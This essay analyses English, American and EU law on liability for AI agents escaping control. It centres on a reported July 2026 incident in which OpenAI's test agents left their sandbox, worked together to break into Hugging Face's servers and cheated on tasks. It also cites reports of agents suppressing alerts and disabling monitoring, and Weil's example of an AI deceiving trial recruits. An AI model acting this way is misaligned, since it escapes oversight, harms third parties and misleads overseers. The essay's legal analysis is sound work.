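The English case closest to an AI escape that causes people financial loss without damaging their property is *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965). The institute kept the foot-and-mouth virus, and the court assumed for the sake of argument that the virus had escaped through carelessness and infected nearby cattle. A firm of auctioneers sued for the business it lost when the government closed local markets to stop the disease spreading. Widgery J accepted that the institute owed a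 duty of care to farmers whose cattle might become infected. But the auctioneers owned no cattle and had no interest in any land to which the virus could have escaped, so their claims in negligence and under *Rylands* both failed.

Blackburn J had himself applied the same limit in *Cattle v Stockton Waterworks* (1875), where a leaking water main made a contractor's tunnelling job more expensive. He reasoned that if the contractor could recover his extra costs, so could every worker who lost wages when a neighbour's reservoir flooded a mine.

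If an escaped agent took Hugging Face offline for a day, the programmers who couldn't work would be in the same position as the auctioneers. Hugging Face itself would be closer to the farmers, because the agents ran code on its servers. But it would still have to show damage to property, and copying a file doesn't damage the original. It would have a better case if the agents had wiped a disk. It could also argue that a server is damaged if nobody can trust it until it is rebuilt, which seems a reasonable extension of the rule.

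Even then, the claim could fail because the rule is tied to land. The *Transco* judges thought that only people with an interest in the affected land could sue, and a company that rents its servers from a cloud provider usually has no interest in the building that houses them. Lord Leggatt doubted that restriction in *Rubis*, but he was mainly concerned with physical injuries and was not proposing to compensate everyone who had lost money.

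Judges have a good reason to limit claims for financial losses, since one escape can cost a practically unlimited number of people money. But the July incident suggests that lost money and stolen data may be the most common results of an AI escape, in which case *Rylands* would not cover most of the harm.

### An earlier attempt to stretch the rule

In *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007), the American law professor Danielle Citron tried to extend *Rylands* to information. She compared databases of sensitive personal information to the reservoirs that powered textile mills and were harmless until their contents escaped. American courts at first resisted *Rylands* because they thought it would hold back economic development. They accepted it once the economy had matured and disasters such as the Johnstown Flood, which killed more than 2,000 people in Pennsylvania in 1889, had made the hazard obvious.

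Citron thought that the information economy had become established enough to withstand the same rule, that legislatures were unlikely to act, and that negligence law could not keep up with fast-changing technology. She therefore proposed strict liability for "bursting cyber-reservoirs of personal data". All three arguments could apply to frontier AI.

But if a court had applied Citron's rule to the July incident, it would have held the wrong company responsible. Hugging Face was keeping the data, so it would have been strictly liable to anyone whose personal information got out, even though it was the victim of the attack. To hold OpenAI liable, the court would have had to treat the model as the hazard. In one respect that is easier to argue than Citron's own case, because leaked data usually does harm only when a criminal uses it, whereas the agents themselves broke into the servers.

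American judges have had nearly twenty years to adopt Citron's proposal, but claims over data breaches still rest mostly on negligence, contract and statute. This suggests that courts may not extend *Rylands* to AI without legislation.

### What English lawyers made of it in 2026

UK Human Rights Blog considers what would happen if an English Hugging Face sued an English OpenAI. It starts with negligence, which could be hard to prove because the flaw may not have been reasonably evident to OpenAI, and the company may not have foreseen that its agents would work together to attack an outside target. The post adds that negligence will be easier to show for later escapes, because developers now know much more about what their agents can do.

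Another possibility is trespass to goods, meaning wrongful interference with somebody's belongings. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court in London found Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. That infection was deliberate, and no English court has yet decided whether this claim is available when nobody meant to get into the victim's system.

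The UK Human Rights Blog post recognises a case for a modified form of strict liability. An agent that can conspire with other agents is likely to do mischief if it escapes, and a claimant who can't see inside an AI system may be unable to prove what went wrong or that anybody was careless. Even so, the post argues that judges are unlikely to create a new rule. It says that most of the reported incidents could support a claim in negligence, and that trespass to goods may fill the gaps.

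This is probably a good prediction of what judges will do, but it leaves the first victim in a weak legal position. The post suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent in July, and the trespass claim is untested. The post also describes *Rylands* as a minor branch of private nuisance and does not discuss *Rubis*, a Privy Council decision that gives an English claimant somewhat better arguments but doesn't solve the problem of financial loss.

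The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reached a similar conclusion about the need for new law. It published its statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), the day before OpenAI's agents reached the open internet. The statement concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately, and it does not bind the courts.

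The Taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with AI harms and that negligence will usually be the main route where there is no contract. It thought that no one would generally be liable without fault, apart from limited cases under the Consumer Protection Act. SCL reports that the Taskforce thought developers of general-purpose models would be less exposed to liability when harm comes from unforeseeable or poorly tested uses by others further down the supply chain. But the July agents had no outside user. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce also thought that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself. That points towards OpenAI being liable, though the claimant would still have to prove negligence.

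Product liability would not fill the gap either. A new EU directive covers software and AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes some facts easier to prove. UK Human Rights Blog notes that the directive protects consumers, not businesses, and that the claimant must still show the product was defective. Hugging Face is a business, and one of the models that attacked it was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

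### Publishing a model on purpose

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer can't control the downloaded copies, and people can remove the safeguards and use the copies for attacks. Publishing weights counts as an escape only if the rule covers things the defendant deliberately released.

Organic farmers in Saskatchewan raised a similar question in *Hoffman v Monsanto*. Monsanto and Bayer had introduced genetically modified canola after the Canadian government approved its unconfined release. The farmers said the crop's commercial use had caused them financial loss, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's case summary. In 2005 the trial judge found that their *Rylands* claim disclosed "no reasonable cause of action", in a passage quoted in Alexi's *How have the courts interpreted the principle in Rylands v Fletcher?*. The Supreme Court of Canada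 (2007) declined to hear an appeal.

The Court of Appeal for Ontario explained the distinction in *Smith v Inco* (2011), a case about a refinery that had released nickel particles for decades as part of its normal work. According to Alexi, the court said that escape "connotes something unintended", and that the cases concern mishaps such as floods, gas leaks and chemical spills. An English judge had taken the same view in *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985). Police had fired a canister of CS gas into a shop to drive out an armed man, and set the building on fire. The judge held that *Rylands* did not apply because the police had fired it deliberately.

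On this reasoning, *Rylands* does not apply to the open publication of a model, however dangerous the model is. This has the uncomfortable result that a developer that tries to contain a model and fails could be strictly liable, while a developer that gives the same model to everybody could not. The difference is easier to defend given the rule's purpose, which is to deal with accidents in which there may be nobody to blame, whereas publication is a decision that a court can examine for carelessness. But a claimant who challenged that decision would have to prove negligence, and would often have to show that the developer should be held responsible for what a stranger did with the model.

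Many models fall between these cases. A developer may sell access to an agent while keeping the weights on its own machines. If the agent goes beyond its instructions and attacks somebody, the developer released the service on purpose but did not intend the attack. This case is much closer to a gas leak than to a sale of seed, because the developer still runs the model and can usually switch it off.

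### Keepers of dangerous animals

Unlike water, an AI agent acts for itself, so an escaped animal may be a better comparison. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes adapting the Animals Act 1971, which governs liability for animals in England and Wales. An agent's user would count as its keeper, and would be strictly liable for the resulting harm if they knew the agent was dangerous and lost control of it. The agent might be dangerous because it lacked safeguards, for example, or because similar agents had committed crimes before.

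Krook accepts that this knowledge requirement could undermine the proposal. An agent may never have behaved dangerously before, and if its misbehaviour is random and sporadic, its user can hardly know about it in advance.

The Act itself deals with part of this problem, because it requires the keeper to have known of the danger only for some species. It treats a species as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of a tiger is liable even if that tiger has always been gentle. For other species, such as dogs and horses, the keeper must have known about the characteristic that made the animal dangerous.

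A similar law for AI could put a frontier model with its hacking filters turned off in the same class as the tiger, because few companies keep one and it could do severe damage. An ordinary phone assistant is more like a dog. Parliament would have to define "species" for AI, since the same model could fall into either class depending on its safeguards.

The knowledge requirement might not be a great obstacle, even for the ordinary assistant. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a group of frightened horses broke out of their field at night, ran onto a main road and collided with a car. The owners had not been careless, and the horses were not unusually nervous. The House of Lords still held the owners liable, by three votes to two, because horses in general tend to bolt when badly frightened and the owners knew this. AI agents that can't complete a task sometimes look for ways to cheat, as they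 did in July. If a court followed the same reasoning, a developer that knew about this general tendency could not avoid liability by showing that the particular agent had never cheated before.

The Act has other advantages over *Rylands*. It covers personal injury, and the animal need not leave anybody's land. A keeper who loses an animal remains responsible for it until someone else becomes its keeper, so he can't avoid liability by letting it go, although he is still liable only for damage.

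Krook treats the user as the keeper, which doesn't fit the July incident because OpenAI set the tasks, ran the agents and switched off the filters. An animal can have more than one keeper under the Act, and an AI version could likewise count both a customer who sets a task and a developer who still runs the model as keepers.

Krook favours strict criminal liability for developers for serious risks to society, by analogy with chemicals that get into waterways or the air. Krook concedes that this may be difficult in practice, because people still find ways around models' safeguards after many years of research.

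### The case for calling AI abnormally dangerous

American strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities doesn't depend on land or on an escape, and some American scholars want to apply it to AI. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. Debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the blasters are, so they must pay for the damage without proof of fault. AI developers say that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking, and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro argues that if care can't remove the risk, developers should be strictly liable too.

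He thinks this would spare judges and juries from working out what cutting-edge research says about reasonable care. It would also give companies a financial reason to develop better safeguards and stop them from leaving other people to bear the costs. A victim could recover the whole loss from either the company that hosts a model or the person who uses it. The law professor Gabriel Weil also argues for strict liability, combined with punitive damages, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

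Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks they could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack might cause physical harm. But strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court called AI testing abnormally dangerous because an agent might shut down a hospital or a water supply, a company that had only lost data might be unable to recover under strict liability, like the mink farmer in *Foster v Preston Mill*.

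The claimant must also show that a serious risk remains even when everybody takes reasonable care. OpenAI could answer that a sandbox with no outside connection would have contained the system. Under Judge Posner's reasoning about the leaking tank car, the claim would then be one for negligence. The claimant might reply that many useful tests need some connection, and that several leading developers have had incidents of this kind. But some of those incidents, including the misconfiguration that Anthropic reported, look like ordinary mistakes. It is not yet clear how much risk remains when a sandbox is well run.

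van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, considered a similar escape two years before it happened. In their example, researchers ask a model to write a sophisticated computer worm, which gets out of the test environment and damages machines around the world. They treated this as a case of negligence. They thought that frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, because few companies develop it and the risks may be unusually large, but that courts are reluctant to add to the list.

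### Misuse, common use and outside benefits

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Usefulness matters more in American law than in English law because it is one of the Second Restatement's six factors.

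In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan makes the fullest argument against strict liability. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although the developer had only provided a good teacher. Because people can use one model for almost anything, its developer would have trouble foreseeing these uses or insuring against them.

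He also argues that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they can't charge for all the good they do. Suppose a feature earns its developer $1 million, gives other people $10 million of benefits and causes $3 million of harm despite reasonable care. Society is $8 million better off with the feature. Under negligence, the developer doesn't have to pay for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented, so it keeps the feature. Under strict liability, it would lose $2 million, so it would withdraw the feature.

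Nineteenth-century judges were less troubled by this. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack, and the court said that a machine "ought to be suppressed" if its owner's profits from it can't cover the damage it does. That makes sense if those profits reflect all of the machine's benefits, but general-purpose AI may benefit many people who pay nothing for it.

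Weil answers that the government should subsidise the kinds of AI development that produce these wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer deals with a particular request. If code could help an attacker, a strictly liable developer would still save money by refusing to provide it, even if most people who ask for it are harmless. The subsidy would have to reward that particular use, and he doubts that legislators could or would design one so precisely.

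A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan sees problems with this too. American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The Third Restatement excludes activities in common usage from strict liability, and dangerous capabilities may soon be widespread. The ability to attack critical infrastructure is also hard to separate from the ability to find flaws in complicated code, which defenders need as much as attackers do. He thinks any sensible line between capabilities would depend on comparing risks with benefits, which negligence law already does more openly.

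These are good objections to strict liability for everything people do with a released model, but they are much weaker against liability for a developer's own escaped agents. In July, OpenAI was running the models itself, and no customer had misused anything. Ramakrishnan describes the escape as the first known case of its kind and says that liability rules must deal with risks inside a company as well as those from releasing a model. A rule limited to models a developer runs for its own purposes would exclude the programming teacher and most of the other difficult examples.

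His argument about wider benefits would still have some force. Tests of dangerous abilities produce information that helps other people stay safe, and strict liability would make those tests more expensive. But the developer decides how well to isolate each test, so it could reduce that expense by improving its sandbox.

Ramakrishnan would rather change how claimants prove negligence. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a person, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless, or the judge could require the developer to prove that it had not been. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court might infer fault without examining the car's data. This would help claimants who can't inspect an AI system. But a developer that could show it had taken reasonable care would still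 pay nothing, however much damage its agents had done.

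## What can civil law do when an escape injures nobody?

A claim for compensation normally fails without a loss, however badly the defendant behaved. In the English case of *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating* (2007), employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, which left small scars on the lining of their lungs. The scars caused no symptoms, but they showed that the men had breathed in fibres that might later kill them. The House of Lords held that the scars, the risk and the worry, even taken together, were not damage, so the men could not claim in negligence. If an AI agent spends an hour inside a hospital's network and changes nothing, the patients have weaker grounds for a negligence claim than those workers had.

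Ramakrishnan would relax this requirement a little. He proposes that developers owe a duty of care against purely economic or emotional injury when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. That would help Hugging Face claim the money it spent after the July attack, but it wouldn't help anyone who had lost nothing. Where civil law acts earlier, it mostly makes somebody pay for precautions or orders somebody to take them.

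### A bill that asks for more damage

One recent proposal goes the other way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that the Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published in July 2026 for American states to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

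- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness in 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over twelve months from one developer's models. Suppose one accident kills 60 people in March and another kills 40 in October. The families of the first 60 would have no claim under the bill until October. If the second accident killed only 39 people, none of the families would ever have a claim under it.

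The infrastructure category doesn't require a death or a set dollar amount of damage. An agent that blacked out a city for a day would probably qualify even if nobody was hurt. The July attack would not, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure.

The Institute gives two main reasons for strict liability. The harm could be too large for any victim to absorb or insure against, and victims can't prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. The first reason fits a rule that applies only above a high threshold of harm, but the second applies just as well to an accident that kills ten people, because their families would have no more access to the evidence than the families of a thousand victims.

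The drafting may let smaller claims in anyway. Section 5 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law, without mentioning the size of the harm. Section 8 preserves every existing common-law claim. The family of a single victim could sue for ordinary strict liability and argue that the legislature had already settled whether the activity is abnormally dangerous, the point that American courts find hardest. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary, describes the activity as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm", so the Institute evidently didn't intend to allow such claims, but the summary is not part of the bill.

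Under this bill, a state attorney general could seek injunctions and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if critical infrastructure was disrupted. It is unclear what would count as a violation before a catastrophe, because section 5 makes developers liable for harm but doesn't prohibit any conduct. Losing control of a model would have no consequence under the bill until the harm crossed the threshold.

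### Paying for the response

American pollution law works very differently. Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually called Superfund, in 1980, after toxic waste turned up beneath a neighbourhood at Love Canal in New York State. Section 107 makes certain parties pay when "a release, or a threatened release" of a hazardous substance causes somebody to spend money responding to it. Those parties include the site's current owner and operator, anyone who owned or operated it when the waste was disposed of there, and companies that arranged for the disposal. The Act defines a release to include leaking and escaping into the environment, and courts have interpreted the liability as strict.

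Civil law can impose liability for the threat of an escape. In *New York v Shore Realty* (1985), a property developer had bought land on Long Island knowing that it held about 700,000 gallons of chemical waste left by others. A federal appeal court held the company liable for what the state had spent on the site. Some of the tanks were already leaking, but the court added that corroding tanks, the company's lack of expertise with hazardous waste and even its lack of a licence amounted to a threatened release. By the same reasoning, a sandbox with known holes would be a threatened release before any AI agent got out.

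Another federal appeal court faced a problem like Lillian Russell's in the Bahamian petrol case, where she had to prove that the leaked petrol had reached her land. In *Dedham Water v Cumberland Farms Dairy* (1989), a water company had built a treatment plant because of chemicals in its wells and blamed a nearby dairy's site. The court held that the company did not have to prove that the dairy's chemicals had reached the wells. It could recover its costs if a release, or the threat of one, had caused it to spend the money and the spending was reasonable. A company that rebuilds its servers after finding an escaped agent in its network is in a similar position, because it often can't tell what the agent left behind.

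The Act has limits that stop people from charging their neighbours for every precaution. The spending must be necessary and consistent with a federal plan for clean-ups, and in *Amoco Oil v Borden* (1989) the court asked whether the hazard justified any response. The Act doesn't compensate people for illness or lost business. It covers only certain substances and excludes petroleum, so it would not have covered Russell's petrol. A site owner can also avoid liability if a stranger was solely responsible and the owner took due care.

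None of this covers software, and without a statute the cost of responding to a near-disaster often stays with whoever responded. When railway tank cars carrying liquefied gas derailed in Flagstaff, Arizona, the city evacuated the area and billed the railway. A federal appeal court held in *City of Flagstaff v Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1983) that the city could not recover the cost, because the public normally pays for emergency services and only the legislature should change that. Private claimants sometimes do better. In *Potter v Firestone* (1993), the Supreme Court of California allowed people who had drunk contaminated water to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill, if the exposure made monitoring reasonably necessary. A hospital that had to monitor its network for months after an intrusion could make a similar argument, though *Potter* concerned toxic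 substances and a court might limit the ruling to them.

A law like Superfund for AI would fit the July incident well, because most of the known loss was what Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs. A legislature would have to define which models are hazardous, as the Act does for chemicals. It would also need some equivalent of the federal clean-up plan, or a company that had neglected its security could charge OpenAI for the whole of a long-overdue upgrade. A developer that lost control of an agent would owe nothing if it caught the agent before anyone else had reason to spend money on a response. After that, it would be liable for those costs, even to companies whose systems the agent had never touched.

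The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 requires operators to take preventive measures without delay when there is an imminent threat of environmental damage, and to inform the authorities if those measures don't remove the threat. A threat is imminent if there is "a sufficient likelihood" that the damage will occur in the near future. The authorities can also order measures, or take them and recover the cost. Liability is strict for a list of hazardous activities, including the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, which is perhaps the listed activity most like running an AI in a sandbox. The Directive gives private victims no right to compensation.

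On 27 June, OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the test continue. A duty like this would have required them to stop the agents if damage to somebody was likely soon. Because the definition refers to likelihood, an honest belief that nothing was wrong might not have excused them. The duty would not apply to an escape that threatened nobody.

The treaties on nuclear accidents also make operators pay for precautions, but only in serious cases. Under the Vienna Convention on civil liability for nuclear damage, as amended in 1997, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable and must carry insurance or other financial security. Its liability includes the cost of reasonable preventive measures taken after an event that creates "a grave and imminent threat" of nuclear damage. If a reactor comes close to releasing radiation and the authorities evacuate nearby villages, the operator can be liable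 for the cost of the evacuation even if the engineers regain control in time. The operator would not be liable under this rule for a fault that never created such a threat, even if its staff had completely lost control of the reactor for an hour.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

No developer can pay more compensation than it and its insurers have. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The claims would bankrupt the developer, so once a possible accident is large enough to do that, the developer has no financial reason to care how much larger it might be. In November, four non-profits sued five AI companies. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance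 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Weil proposes punitive damages, which American courts can add to compensation to punish and deter. He would award them when an AI system does harm that money can compensate, in circumstances that could easily have led to an uninsurable disaster. In his example, a system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its willingness to deceive people when it did, because a more cunning system might have hidden it until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the company responsible pay for the risk of the larger disaster as well as for the side effects.

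In a hypothetical example, a developer can pay at most $10 billion, and its tests carry a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the total harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer would pay only $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100,000 a year. It would save money by not buying a $1 million safeguard that removed the whole risk.

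Suppose the same tests also have a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a near miss. If courts charged the developer $9.99 billion for each near miss, its expected yearly liability would rise by $99.9 million to $100 million, the same as the expected harm. The developer would then buy the safeguard. But if near misses were a hundred times rarer, each award would have to be $999 billion, which the developer couldn't pay.

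| | Compensation only | 1,000 near misses for each disaster | 10 near misses for each disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a near miss | Not relevant | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Award needed for each near miss | None | $9.99 billion | $999 billion |
| Amount the developer would pay | None | $9.99 billion | $10 billion |
| Total expected liability per year | $100,000 | $100 million | $1.1 million |

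The two ratios in the table are Weil's. He concedes that with ten near misses for each disaster, even punitive damages would probably not make developers guard against the worst risks. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm might produce no near misses at all.

Weil also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to awards without making large ones much less likely. He would therefore make the award depend on how closely the risk of the small accident is connected to the risk of a large one. In July, a properly isolated sandbox would have protected Hugging Face and made worse escapes less likely, so the connection was close. Blocking only the agents' access to Hugging Face would have prevented that accident but done little to prevent others.

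A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster, and the award would change in proportion. If the true chance in the example were 1 in a million, the right award for each near miss would be $999 million, not $9.99 billion. An appeal court seems very unlikely to approve either figure on current evidence.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *TXO Production v Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraudulent scheme that had caused only $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the scheme could have cost its victim millions. That seems to support Weil. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the Court explained that only potential harm to the claimant counts, and that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Hugging Face could perhaps recover for harm the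 agents might have done to it, but not for harm they might have done to a hospital. The Court also said in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. English courts are stricter still. Since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), they have awarded punitive damages only in narrow categories that a badly isolated test is unlikely to fit.

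A legislature might avoid the problem by making developers pay the state a penalty for the risk itself. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund and requiring developers to insure the training and deployment of advanced systems. Under Weil's near-miss proposal, however, a developer that lost control of a model and injured nobody would pay nothing, because courts can award punitive damages only after someone has suffered compensable harm.

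### Orders against threatened harm

A court can order a defendant to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, but only on convincing evidence that the harm is coming. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a chemical manufacturer was piling up waste beside a river in Lancashire. Within a few years the heap would begin to ooze a poisonous liquid, and a paper maker downstream, who needed clean water, asked for an injunction. The judge refused. He required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage, and he thought it quite possible that the manufacturer would find a way to keep the liquid out of the river.

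The Supreme Court of Illinois was more willing to intervene in *Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services* (1981), whose facts resembled those of *Rylands v Fletcher*. A company with a state permit was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine. The company's experts thought the site was safe, while the village's experts expected the ground to sink and let the chemicals out. The court ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Ryan, concurring, wrote that a court should require a lower probability of harm before intervening when the possible harm is more severe.

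Ryan's principle is useful to anyone who fears an AI disaster, but they still need evidence. Two men once asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. No harm could be more severe, but an appeal court held in *Sancho v US Department of Energy* (2010) that a speculative fear did not entitle them to sue. The evidence about AI is better, since agents have repeatedly escaped and broken into real organisations, but it supports a fear of further intrusions much more strongly than a fear of deaths.

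When agents choose their own targets, it is hard for a private claimant to get a court order against future attacks. In *City of Los Angeles v Lyons* (1983), a motorist sued after police officers choked him unconscious at a traffic stop. The US Supreme Court held that he could claim damages for what they had done but could not get an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would have the same difficulty in a federal court, because OpenAI's agents attacked it once but could attack anybody next.

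State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on who may sue, and those now seeking orders against AI developers have sued there. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court in Highlands County to bar OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The underlying suit is mainly about chatbots that allegedly encouraged young people to commit crimes. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

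The four non-profits ask for much more. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. One of the five practices they call unlawful is deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, which comes close to treating the danger of losing control as a wrong in itself. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. The non-profits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from the companies' models. This may be enough to let them sue, because the Supreme Court of California held in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can satisfy the requirement by diverting staff time to respond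 to a threat to its mission. They would still have to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair.

A judge who accepted their evidence could make a narrower order. In *Reserve Mining v EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mine waste with asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied nearby towns with drinking water. An appeal court found a reasonable medical concern but no proof that the fibres would probably harm anybody. It ordered the company to stop, but allowed it a reasonable time to arrange disposal on land. A comparable order for AI might require a developer to isolate its hacking tests completely, or to suspend them until an outside expert had inspected the sandbox. Judges would find that much easier to justify than a ban on new models.

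OpenAI might reply that no order is necessary because it has already acted, but accounts of what it did conflict. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which a spokesperson said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's request and would not resume until it had added safeguards. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports California's claim that the pause began on 25 September, three days before the request, and ended on 1 October. A six-day pause wouldn't persuade many judges that the danger had passed.

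Past losses of control can support a claim for an injunction but are not enough to justify one. The claimant must also show that there will probably be more, that they threaten serious harm, and that compensation afterwards would be inadequate. The last point should be the easiest of the three to prove if the threatened disaster would bankrupt the developer.

### Public nuisance and California's case against OpenAI

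An attorney general can sue for public nuisance even if nobody has been injured. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river, and the usual remedy is a court order to end it. In California, the nuisance must affect a whole community or neighbourhood, or a considerable number of people. England also has a civil claim for public nuisance, which continues alongside the new criminal offence.

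California's suit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to abate a public nuisance. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without them. A developer that had never promised to test safely could use that fact to answer the claim that it misled the public, but not the claim that it endangered people.

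The complaint relies heavily on loss of control. It describes the Hugging Face attack as one of many and cites the more than 80 incidents that OpenAI has admitted. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information and would not detail every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

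The complaint argues that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This allegation would suit a claim for response costs because it describes a loss that many people already bear, even though no agent has attacked most of them.

California is seeking an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, OpenAI's profits from the practices in question, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so for the escapes themselves, the injunction matters much more than the penalties. Misleading statements could cost far more because a court can count them separately. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeal court upheld penalties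 of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of its deceptive communications.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. These steps may help OpenAI argue that an injunction is unnecessary. But saying that every lab has the problem is a risky defence to a nuisance claim, because it suggests the danger is widespread and likely to continue.

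No court has yet ruled on the nuisance claim, and the hardest part will be showing interference with a public right. Breaking into one company's servers is mainly a wrong to that company, even if hundreds of agents do it. California answers in its complaint that a future escape could put any product or service that uses a computer or the internet at risk. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that the state fears for power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks. To succeed, California would have to connect that fear with what OpenAI's agents have done.

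### Lead paint and opioids

The best precedent for the state is its own litigation over lead paint. Ten Californian cities and counties sued manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous to children. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld an order that three companies pay to remove it from houses built before 1951. The companies argued that the inside of a private house did not involve public rights. The court disagreed, reasoning that housing, like water and electricity, is an essential community resource. The internet is at least as good a candidate for being such a resource.

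The court also distinguished the payment from damages, because the money was for removing a hazard. The officials therefore did not have to prove that paint had poisoned a child in any particular house. This helps California against OpenAI, since the state could ask for safer testing without identifying the next victim. But lead paint had already harmed a great many children, and the companies had deliberately promoted the use that harmed them. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anybody, and the company didn't promote attacks on other people's servers.

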